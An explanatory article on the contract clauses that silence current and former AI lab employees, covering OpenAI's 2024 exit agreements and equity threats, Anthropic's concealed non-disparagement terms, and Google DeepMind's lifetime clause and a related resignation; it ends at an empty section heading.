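# Non-disparagement agreements, secrecy clauses and canary statements among AI lab employees

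## What do confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses forbid?

Companies that build advanced AI systems use contracts to limit what current and former staff may say about their employer. Some contracts protect technical secrets. Others stop the signer from criticising the company, and a few have stopped people from revealing that they signed. The practice became a public controversy in 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the papers that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. Restrictive terms have since become public at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Many of the people under contract know first-hand how a company tests its models and what the tests found, so the wording of their contracts affects what outsiders can learn about AI safety.

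A warrant canary is a company's regular public statement that it has received no secret government demand for data. If the statement stops appearing, the company may have received one. In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapted the idea to AI companies by inviting former OpenAI staff to declare publicly that they are not bound by a non-disparagement agreement.

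### The clauses

A confidentiality clause, or NDA (non-disclosure agreement), is a promise not to disclose non-public information learned at work. Hrdy and Seaman point out in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) that most of these clauses also contain a promise not to *use* the information. A researcher could therefore breach one by reusing an unpublished training method at a new employer, even without telling anyone about it.

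A confidentiality clause covers whatever the contract defines as confidential, even if it isn't a trade secret. Information is legally a trade secret only if outsiders don't generally know it and can't easily work it out, and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (ProMarket, 2024) describes an employee of a staffing agency who promised not to use or reveal "any confidential information of any kind, nature, or description" concerning the agency's business. The agreement had no exception for things that everybody in the industry already knew.

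A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It applies to statements that make the company look bad, regardless of where the speaker got the information, so it can forbid opinions and true remarks about public facts. Sometimes the company makes the same promise in return, which lawyers call mutual non-disparagement.

The scope of non-interference clauses is less clear. The signer promises not to disrupt the company's relationships with others, such as employees, suppliers and investors. OpenAI's exit papers included such a clause, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* at first treated it as a ban on anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, objected that it was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves. His reading fits the wording better, because the clause lists relationships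 and never mentions the company's value. Still, someone deciding whether to testify for a regulation that investors dislike would want a lawyer's opinion first.

Last, a self-concealing clause forbids the signer to reveal the agreement or its contents. By itself, the clause hides very little about the company, but it also conceals the other promises in the agreement. People who don't know that a former employee agreed not to criticize the company may take that person's silence for contentment.

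### Where they appear, and what a refusal costs

Employees usually agree to confidentiality in their employment contract, on or before their first day. One survey that Hrdy and Seaman cite estimated that a confidentiality clause definitely or probably covered 57% of US employees in 2017, and another 8.5% did not know whether they had one. Some employment contracts also ban criticism of the employer, which is less expected. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, describes a non-disparagement term in Google DeepMind's employment contracts that continues after people leave.

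Non-disparagement clauses are more often found in exit agreements, the contracts that companies offer to departing employees. The employee typically gives up the right to sue and gets severance pay. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, Amy Spurling, a human-resources veteran who runs the benefits software company Compt, said she had never seen an exit agreement without a non-disparagement clause and recommended asking for a mutual one.

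Three of the four clauses appear in an ordinary severance agreement from outside the AI industry, which McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, gave to workers it had permanently furloughed. The agreement barred them from disclosing proprietary information and from making statements to the hospital's employees or the public "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer". It also required them to keep its terms secret from everyone except a spouse or professional adviser, a clause The National Law Review describes as common. The US labour board later ruled against these provisions, but the law firm Littler calls them relatively standard under the precedents of the time.

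The amount an employee loses by refusing to sign varies much more. In an ordinary layoff, it is the severance. Fortune mentions packages of up to three months' pay and benefits at Twitter and up to five at Salesforce. Losing that can hurt, but severance comes on top of what the employee has already earned and still keeps.

Equity can give departing employees a financial reason to accept these clauses. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, options to buy shares, or units whose value follows the company's. Employees earn these in instalments, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Someone who quits before the first instalment, or "cliff", leaves with none. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a tech worker's compensation. If an employer can cancel vested equity when a departing employee refuses to sign, refusing costs that person pay for work already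 done, perhaps millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called such a threat "egregious and unusual" when Vox asked about OpenAI's.

An employer can also exert pressure without threatening to cancel anyone's shares. A private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and the company has a large say in who can sell them. Cooley GO's *Secondary Sales of Private Company Stock*, a law firm's guide for founders, explains how such sales work. When a company arranges a sale, it decides which holders may take part. It often admits only current employees, and may let each sell only a small part of their vested holdings, such as 10%. If a holder finds a buyer outside these sales, the company may have a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself. Increasingly, company bylaws also require the board to approve any transfer.

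Restricted stock units are promises of shares at a later date. Employees must work for a set period to earn the shares, and often receive them only once the company goes public or is sold, unless the board waives that second condition. These rules are in bylaws and award agreements, which most employees will have stopped thinking about long before they resign.

Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* (2026) reports that private companies increasingly hold such sales on a recurring basis, which gives staff more chances to sell. The board must still authorise each one. A former employee with valuable unsold shares therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company for years, whatever the exit agreement contains. Cooley GO's guide adds that boards should decide on transfers in good faith and in the company's best interest, but a former employee would have trouble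 proving that a refusal was punishment.

A company's power over employees' equity doesn't influence people who don't know about it. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who became head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models, could sell her OpenAI equity only intermittently. In her comment on the LessWrong post, she wrote that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could block a sale or take the equity back.

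### How hard a clause bites

Clauses with the same name can differ a great deal in practice. Hrdy and Seaman made the best available count of these differences by coding 446 confidentiality agreements from trade secret cases in US federal courts between May 2016 and May 2017. They concede that their sample may be skewed, because companies that sue former workers may also write the broadest contracts. The sample provides no direct evidence about AI companies, but it does show what employers feel able to ask for.

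Of the 446 agreements, 93% had no time limit. The hospital's severance agreement also applied "at all times hereafter". A permanent promise to keep technical information secret may matter less than it seems, since a training method from several years ago is often public or obsolete. But a permanent promise not to criticise the company remains relevant because it also covers whatever the company does in future.

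Defamation law generally protects true statements, but a non-disparagement clause does so only if it includes an exception for them. According to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), a former general counsel of the US labour board considered that a clause might be lawful if it covered only "maliciously untrue" statements, meaning ones the speaker knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for whether they are. Under that wording, a former researcher could publish an honest criticism even if it turned out to be wrong. The hospital's wording forbids even accurate criticism, and because it includes the word "could", the employer need not show any actual harm to its image.

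Nearly 40% of the agreements in the sample (177) excluded no category of information from protection, and only nine of those 177 allowed disclosures required by law, such as answering a subpoena. Just 4% of the whole sample exempted the worker's general skills and knowledge. As an example of how restrictive confidentiality agreements can be, Hrdy and Seaman describe a securities trader whose contract covered all information "used or usable in" trading, which effectively barred him from trading for life.

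Of the agreements, 79% provided for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. In 60%, the worker conceded in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which an employer normally has to prove to get an injunction. The employer could recover its legal fees under 48% of the agreements, and 4% fixed a sum of money beforehand. With a fixed sum, the signer at least knows the worst case, whereas OpenAI's exit papers made the signer liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no ceiling.

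Employers rarely collect money for a breach. Omar Ochoa, a Texas lawyer who represents plaintiffs, told Fortune that monitoring and suing former staff usually isn't worth the money, so the agreement serves mainly as a deterrent, and that enforcement is more common against executives. Lanza (2026) likewise argues in *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* that confidentiality agreements in general discourage workers from voicing concerns even when no employer enforces them. If so, the remedies matter mainly because cautious people worry about what might happen.

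Confidentiality clauses also differ in whether the signer may mention the agreement at all. The hospital's clause covered the agreement's terms. A worker could presumably tell a friend that she had signed a severance agreement, but she could not say that it banned criticism, because the ban was one of its terms. OpenAI's papers were stricter, according to Piper, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Nobody has a good count of how common either version is. Hrdy and Seaman recorded whether each agreement was itself confidential, but they warn that secret agreements are less likely to turn up in a public court file.

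### Four statements by one researcher

Suppose a safety researcher leaves an AI company. Her employment contract has a confidentiality clause with no time limit and an exception for public information. Her exit agreement uses the wording of the hospital's non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. She wants to say four things.

Both clauses would forbid an employee from saying, "Before release, the model gave usable instructions for a cyberattack in 12 of our 50 tests." The confidentiality clause applies because the company never published this result, and the non-disparagement clause applies because the result makes the company look careless. If the model had passed all 50 tests, only the confidentiality clause would apply. Releasing an employee from a non-disparagement clause therefore doesn't allow her to disclose unpublished test results.

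*"The company's published safety report tests too little to support its conclusion."* Anyone could reach this view by reading the report, so her exception for public information means the confidentiality clause does not apply, as long as she keeps to what is in the report. The non-disparagement clause still applies. Barnes made the same distinction, saying that confidentiality already covers criticism based on something seen inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause makes a difference only for criticism based on public information. She also recalled assuming, when she signed, that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. Many signers may assume the same, but the hospital's wording does not support it.

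The statement *"I signed an agreement not to criticise the company"* is neutral in tone and discloses nothing about AI, but the self-concealing clause still forbids it because the promise not to criticise is one of the agreement's terms. If the clause covered only the terms, she could still say that she had signed an exit agreement, but a clause like OpenAI's would forbid that too.

*"I am reporting to the regulator that the company left a dangerous test result out of its filing."* Read literally, the confidentiality clause forbids this statement, because it passes on internal information and the clause has no exception for officials. Whether the non-disparagement clause forbids it depends on the wording. The hospital's clause covered statements to employees and "the general public", and a regulator is arguably neither. OpenAI's covered statements to "any third party", which would include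 a regulator. If the employee attaches her exit agreement as evidence, she also breaches the secrecy clause. In many cases the law overrides all of these promises when the report is a protected disclosure, meaning one that a statute protects if it is made to specified recipients, but she would not learn that from reading the clauses.

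## What did OpenAI require of departing staff?

By 2017 at the latest, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still only a non-profit, commented under the post that the agreement didn't threaten to take equity because there was none. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in a message to staff leaked to Vox that the equity provision dated from 2019.

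### The equity agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of any future profits, through holding companies named Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023) contains the rules for people who left. A quarter of a person's units vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years.

Section 7.5 of the agreement gave anyone who left 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they didn't, the company would reduce their units to zero, including vested ones, and they would have to return some of the money they had already received.

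A general release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. Section 7.5 calls for a release covering "all matters relating to the Company" up to the departure and does not mention criticism or secrecy. A new employee who read the clause carefully would therefore have expected to give up only the right to bring some lawsuits on leaving.

Nobody could transfer units without OpenAI's consent, so a former employee could not freely sell to a private buyer. Vox found that the documents governing the equity also let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". They gave it the same discretion over who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales that the company organised.

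### The exit papers

OpenAI (2024) gave people who resigned a letter and a contract. The letter confirmed the departure and instructed anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Kwon, listed as general counsel, signed the letter. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap signed the contract, titled "General Release", for the company.

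The first paragraph of the contract states that the employee will keep their already vested units in return for signing, and the second states that there will be no other payment. Departing OpenAI staff were therefore making their promises to keep pay they had already earned, rather than to receive severance.

The contract contained a waiver of legal claims, as the equity agreement required, but it also contained promises unrelated to lawsuits. In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. The paragraph lists "disparaging" separately from "defamatory" and has no exception for true statements, so accurate criticism could be a breach. The ban also covered statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, equity holders and lawyers, so a former researcher could not safely criticise the chief executive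 or a major investor.

One phrase narrowed the ban slightly, to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could argue that a measured technical critique had a different purpose, though few people would want to risk their savings on that argument. The ban had no end date, which is why Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life.

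Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the contract's own terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If a spouse or parent disclosed them, the employee was liable for the breach. Piper described a ban on even acknowledging the agreement. This version of the contract is slightly narrower, because it covers the terms and the settlement amount but not the fact of having signed something. A former employee could perhaps have mentioned signing a general release, but listeners would not have learned from that about a ban on criticism.

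A signer who breached the agreement could face unlimited damages. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could also seek an injunction, recover its legal fees if it won, and take back whatever the employee had received under the contract, including the equity. Because the promises never expired, a signer could lose that equity for a breach at any time.

Although the non-disparagement clause referred to "any third party", a former employee could still file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. The contract also made exceptions for court orders, reports of sexual harassment and workers' right to act together under US labour law. But the employee gave up existing whistleblowing and retaliation claims as far as the law allowed, along with any money an agency might recover on the employee's behalf. Terms of this kind later led to a complaint to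 the US securities regulator. None of the exceptions covered speaking to a journalist, publishing a critical essay or warning a friend who was considering a job at OpenAI.

### Seven days to sign

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity agreement allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that the contract "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

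A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract this long. Yet in paragraph 9, signers had to confirm that they were acting without duress and that they either had used a lawyer or had chosen not to.

Most people signed, but one former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged. He would keep his units, but because a private sale also needed the company's consent, he could not sell them unless OpenAI changed its mind or its shares became publicly tradable.

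The second threat was less drastic than cancellation and easier to defend in public, because a company that bars someone from every sale can still truthfully say it never took back that person's equity. OpenAI didn't answer directly when Vox asked whether it had used the tactic or planned to. It remains unclear who authorised the letter.

OpenAI may not have required every departing employee to sign the agreement. Geoffrey Irving, a former employee who later joined the UK AI Safety Institute, said he had not signed it. Piper understood that OpenAI had never offered it to him, and wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that this was some reason to think the company had not imposed it uniformly in every period.

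### Two people who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly in building artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). In a statement reproduced in full in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. After thinking hard about it, he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

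Published accounts put his potential loss at about 85% of his family's net worth and at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 in other assets. The dollar figure is a paper value, though, since he could have collected it only in a sale that OpenAI permitted.

Piper initially reported that he had to surrender his equity. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

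The dates help to reconcile these accounts. Kokotajlo left in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before the end of May. On 23 May, OpenAI promised to leave all vested units alone, including those of people who had not signed. It could therefore truthfully claim never to have cancelled his units, but that does not show what it would have done if the story had stayed private. The threat could also work without OpenAI cancelling any units, as long as people believed it and signed.

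Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, also refused to sign. By his own account, which Zvi summarises, OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest and offered him that equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit documents. His case was different because OpenAI was offering him something he had not yet earned, as in an ordinary severance deal. Aschenbrenner believed the company had fired him over a security memo he had shared with the board. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

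### What Altman knew

The agreements came to light after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message, while Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." People speculated about why former employees were so quiet. On 17 May, Piper reported that she had seen the exit agreement and that it explained their silence.

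Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

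Piper's second report, published by Vox with the documents on 22 May, made that statement harder to accept. Altman had signed the last page of the April 2023 equity papers, which contained the cancellation power, three times. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us" but did not answer the question.

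Altman's signature proves that he approved the equity agreement, but not that he read it. The cancellation clause is one paragraph in a long legal document and refers only to a release of claims. He could have known about it without knowing that the staff who handled departures had attached a lifelong ban on criticism to it. But his apology was about the equity provision itself, which was in a document he had signed a year earlier.

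Kwon is in a weaker position. His name was on the letter that said plainly that people had to sign to keep their units. He wrote to staff that the team "did catch this ~month ago", which would put the discovery around April, and took the blame for not catching it sooner. OpenAI did not write to its former employees until late May, after both Vox reports.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who later moved to Anthropic, stated in a sworn declaration in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He made the declaration for a brief that 12 former employees wanted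 to submit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

Markov's declaration is evidence of what Altman told staff, but it adds little about what Altman knew. According to The Decoder, Markov based the charge on documents with Altman's signature, which surfaced after Altman had denied knowing about the agreements. The charge is an inference from the same papers that Vox had published. Markov worked for a competitor when he made it, which might have given him a motive, but he also told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

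The court never weighed his account because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She found that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her. A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk announced that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman knew about the exit papers.

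### The release emails

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI acknowledged in a memo to former employees that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release of "a majority" of past employees.

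The emails did not all use the same words. Three former employees described theirs in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*:

| Recipient | What OpenAI wrote | Effect on the secrecy clause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who worked there in 2017 and had no equity | It was "releasing" the person from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision | None |
| Another former employee | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Included in the statement, but only as an intention |
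| Beth Barnes | It would release her from those two provisions in the exit agreement, and "does not intend to enforce" them in other documents she had signed | None |

(A non-solicitation provision is a promise not to recruit a former employer's staff or pursue its customers.)

The first wording is firmer because it frees the person from the two clauses outright, but it leaves the rest of the agreement in place. The 2017 employee could now criticise OpenAI but was still bound by the secrecy clause, and so felt unable to write "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement", since that would reveal that the agreement had existed. The employee asked HR for permission to disclose it and received it.

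The second wording covers the whole agreement, including secrecy, but OpenAI only described its current intention. Zvi objected that not intending to enforce a clause is very different from revoking it. He was right about this email but wrong to treat it as all OpenAI had offered, since other people received releases.

It is unclear why the wording varied. The 2017 employee supposed that people who left after 2019, when equity was at stake, had received the broader version. Barnes doesn't fit that pattern, because she had owned equity and was still released from only two provisions. She also pointed out that, under paragraph 19 of the exit agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, but she had received what she called an informal email. Under the same paragraph, waiving one provision does not waive any other unless the company expressly says so, which is another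 reason not to read a release from the non-disparagement clause as permission to discuss the contract.

Few people announced publicly that OpenAI had released them, and the post suggested that it had not written to everyone. Piper disagreed in the comments. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her that they were free. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who signed earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Her sample was small and consisted of people willing to talk to a journalist, but she had also publicly invited anyone OpenAI had left out to contact her confidentially, and no one had.

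### Who had mutual agreements

OpenAI's statement did not name anyone covered by the exception for mutual agreements. Piper wrote that the group included Sutskever and probably the leadership of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Jacob Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered the original group who left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other former senior OpenAI staff. Neither Piper nor Hilton published an agreement that would confirm the names.

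The exception makes some sense for OpenAI, which would otherwise have released the other person while remaining bound itself. A senior person who negotiated mutual terms was also in a better position than a researcher with a seven-day deadline. But if the guesses are right, the exception left the clause in force for some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's early safety decisions, several of whom now run its main competitor.

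### How far the non-interference clause reached

The release emails also bear on the dispute over non-interference. The post first described this as a ban on anything that might damage OpenAI's business, while Hilton read it only as a ban on taking the company's business relationships. Its writers replied to him that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that a clause listing employees, suppliers and investors seemed broad enough to include the company's valuation. They added a note about his objection. Hilton is not a lawyer, and the writers conceded that they weren't either.

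Paragraph 11 of the contract gives Hilton some further support. It sets out the penalties for breaking the "non-solicitation obligations set forth in this Agreement", and the closest thing to such an obligation is the sentence on non-interference. If that sentence is the non-solicitation clause, the emails that released people from "non-disparagement and non-solicitation" released them from it too. If it is a separate and much wider promise, as the authors first believed, the emails left it in force.

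Another commenter pointed out that even under Hilton's narrower reading of non-interference, a safety evaluation or policy paper highly critical of OpenAI might count as disparagement. Hilton accepted that it was highly inappropriate for OpenAI to issue these agreements so widely, and that they did more damage the more prominent the signer was. But he argued that most people in policy jobs would not have felt much constrained in their official work.

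### Share sales after the apology

The May promises protected units from cancellation but did not guarantee that people could sell them. Vox had asked about this, and a spokesperson said that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". But OpenAI had held three tender rounds since 2021, and former staff typically got their turn months after current employees, according to an internal document that CNBC (2024) described. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offerings had also penalised former employees who had joined competitors.

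In June 2024, OpenAI changed these rules to treat current and former employees the same in its annual tender offers, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. By December it was running a sale under the looser rules, and Fortune noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. The change was probably worth more to former staff than the promise never to cancel units, because when one of them challenged cancellation, OpenAI had threatened instead to exclude them from sales. However, the change was only to company policy, which OpenAI could reverse more easily than a contract.

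In April 2025, OpenAI cut the wait before a new employee's first equity vests from the usual 12 months to six, and in December it told staff it was ending the wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI presented the change as a way to encourage new employees to take risks. Someone who resigns after a few months can now also leave with vested equity, which gives them a reason to care how OpenAI treats former employees when it next arranges an equity sale.

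## What have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies required?

A few weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements in 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of using similar agreements. He claimed, based on private information he said he couldn't share, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

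An Anthropic employee replied that they had read their contract carefully and found nothing like this in it. Another commenter pointed out that this was weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff could have said the same until they saw their exit papers. A former Anthropic employee then wrote that they had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement when they left in mid-2022. They didn't think they were the person Habryka had in mind, so at least two people had probably signed one.

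### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied publicly to Habryka that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against past signers who raised safety concerns.

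McCandlish confirmed most of the allegation but played down the secrecy, saying only that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear and forbade it. The employee who had left in 2022 agreed, saying that their agreement explicitly banned any discussion of its existence or terms. On this point it was stricter than OpenAI's published contract, which kept only its terms secret. The former employee added that they would not be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

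In a second comment, Anthropic wrote that it was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, even if a secrecy clause had previously prevented it. Habryka still wanted Anthropic to state plainly that such agreements had existed. Anthropic had not quite done so, though its decision to lift the secrecy clauses suggests that it had used them.

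Anthropic didn't say in its reply how many people had signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one person who left in mid-2023 said he had never received such an agreement. Habryka asked whether people who resigned had also been offered severance agreements. If they had, the number of signers would be much larger. Anthropic also said it would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements, so anyone with one probably remained bound.

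The promise about safety concerns was narrower than a release from the whole agreement. The employee from 2022 asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the clause against other criticism. Anthropic then released that person from the whole agreement, but its position on everyone else remained unclear. For example, a former employee who wanted to criticize the company's lobbying as misleading would have had to guess whether that criticism counted as a safety concern.

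Another commenter asked why Anthropic had waited. The company started removing the terms about two weeks after Piper's first report on OpenAI, which suggests that the scandal prompted the review. If it had announced the change then, people who had signed would have learned sooner that they could talk about it. It explained its policy only after Habryka made his accusation.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities in its models. Any such clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This was firmer than a comment on a forum, and it ruled out clauses that had to be kept secret, like those of 2022. Anthropic could still use a clause to ban criticism unrelated to safety. It can also rewrite the policy, and has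 done so several times.

### Were Anthropic's terms unusual?

Some commenters defended Anthropic by saying that these terms are ordinary. One startup founder had received severance letter templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. The law firm's version banned disparaging statements to the media, industry groups, customers and current or former employees, among others. It also required secrecy about the letter's "terms and contents" and the negotiations that led to it.

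The founder also explained why companies can want such terms without bad intentions. Dismissals are often bitter, and an employer that answers a former employee's public complaint may create new legal risks or reveal private facts about other staff. Keeping the terms secret stops the next person who leaves from demanding the same payment. Someone who would rather speak loses only the severance, which is a few weeks' or months' pay.

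He was probably right that the terms were common, since Amy Spurling, a human-resources veteran, told Fortune much the same. The stakes did differ from those at OpenAI, although Anthropic has never published the sums it offered. But the reason for keeping severance payments secret doesn't apply to the non-disparagement clause. Anthropic could have kept the amount secret and still let people say that they had promised not to criticise it. Habryka also complained that Anthropic presented itself as a company that its own employees would hold to account. An ordinary software startup makes no such claim, so it loses less when its former staff don't speak up.

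One commenter thought the clauses would be a minor failing by Anthropic's leaders if a lawyer had put them in a first draft and no departing employee had ever objected, but much worse if the leaders had asked for them or had kept them after someone tried to negotiate them away. Nobody outside the company knows which of these happened.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

While questioning McCandlish, Habryka said it would have been "very weird" to ask new employees for a non-disparagement promise. McCandlish's statement suggested that Anthropic had done this in some countries, and in the autumn of 2026 it emerged that Google DeepMind had done it in London, where it is based.

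The Washington Post reported on the clause on 3 November 2026. According to IBTimes in *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the newspaper had reviewed an employment contract and interviewed two current workers, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The contract barred staff from criticising Google even after they left. Many had to sign it to get the job, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

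DeepMind's researchers agreed to the clause in their employment contracts before their first day, when they knew little about what they might later want to criticise. They had no second chance to refuse it when they resigned. People leaving OpenAI were given the clause in an exit agreement, so they could at least weigh their equity against speaking freely. The reports mention no threat to the equity of DeepMind's researchers, so the main risk for a critic there was a lawsuit.

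Non-disclosure agreements had already limited what a union could say about DeepMind, though they did not concern AI safety. In 2022 Matt Whaley, an officer of the trade union Unite, said he had advised five DeepMind employees on informal complaints of sexual harassment since 2018. He told Fortune (2022) that the case then in the news was not the worst he had handled there, but that non-disclosure agreements prevented him from saying more.

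### Sofia Liguori's resignation

The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She described her case in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). During her maternity leave, she became increasingly aware of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Liguori concluded that the contract made her employer complicit in what she regarded as genocide in Gaza.

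When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She began posting news articles in internal channels, and said that any containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language. Two months later, leaked documents showed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to tip off Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. The code had much the same purpose as a warrant canary, but only Israel could read it.

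In late April 2026 Google signed a classified agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against it. The following week DeepMind's UK staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Liguori had supported the union effort, but she had had enough and stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement. She used up her sick leave and holiday and formally resigned on 20 October.

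In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed the technology they were building would have a net positive effect on society. She then gave interviews to The Intercept, the BBC and others, although her contract forbade her to criticise the company. She told Breese she had long been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She also made her employment contract public, which let outsiders examine the clause.

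Most of what she said didn't depend on secrets. She had worked on neither military contract, and journalists had already reported on both, so the main obstacle to calling Google complicit was the non-disparagement clause, not confidentiality. Some of her criticism concerned safeguards. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she argued that companies were handing over AI with no restrictions and giving up any power to monitor its use. Someone could agree with her about safeguards without sharing her view of Gaza, and the clause covered both opinions equally.

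### The staff protest and Google's answer

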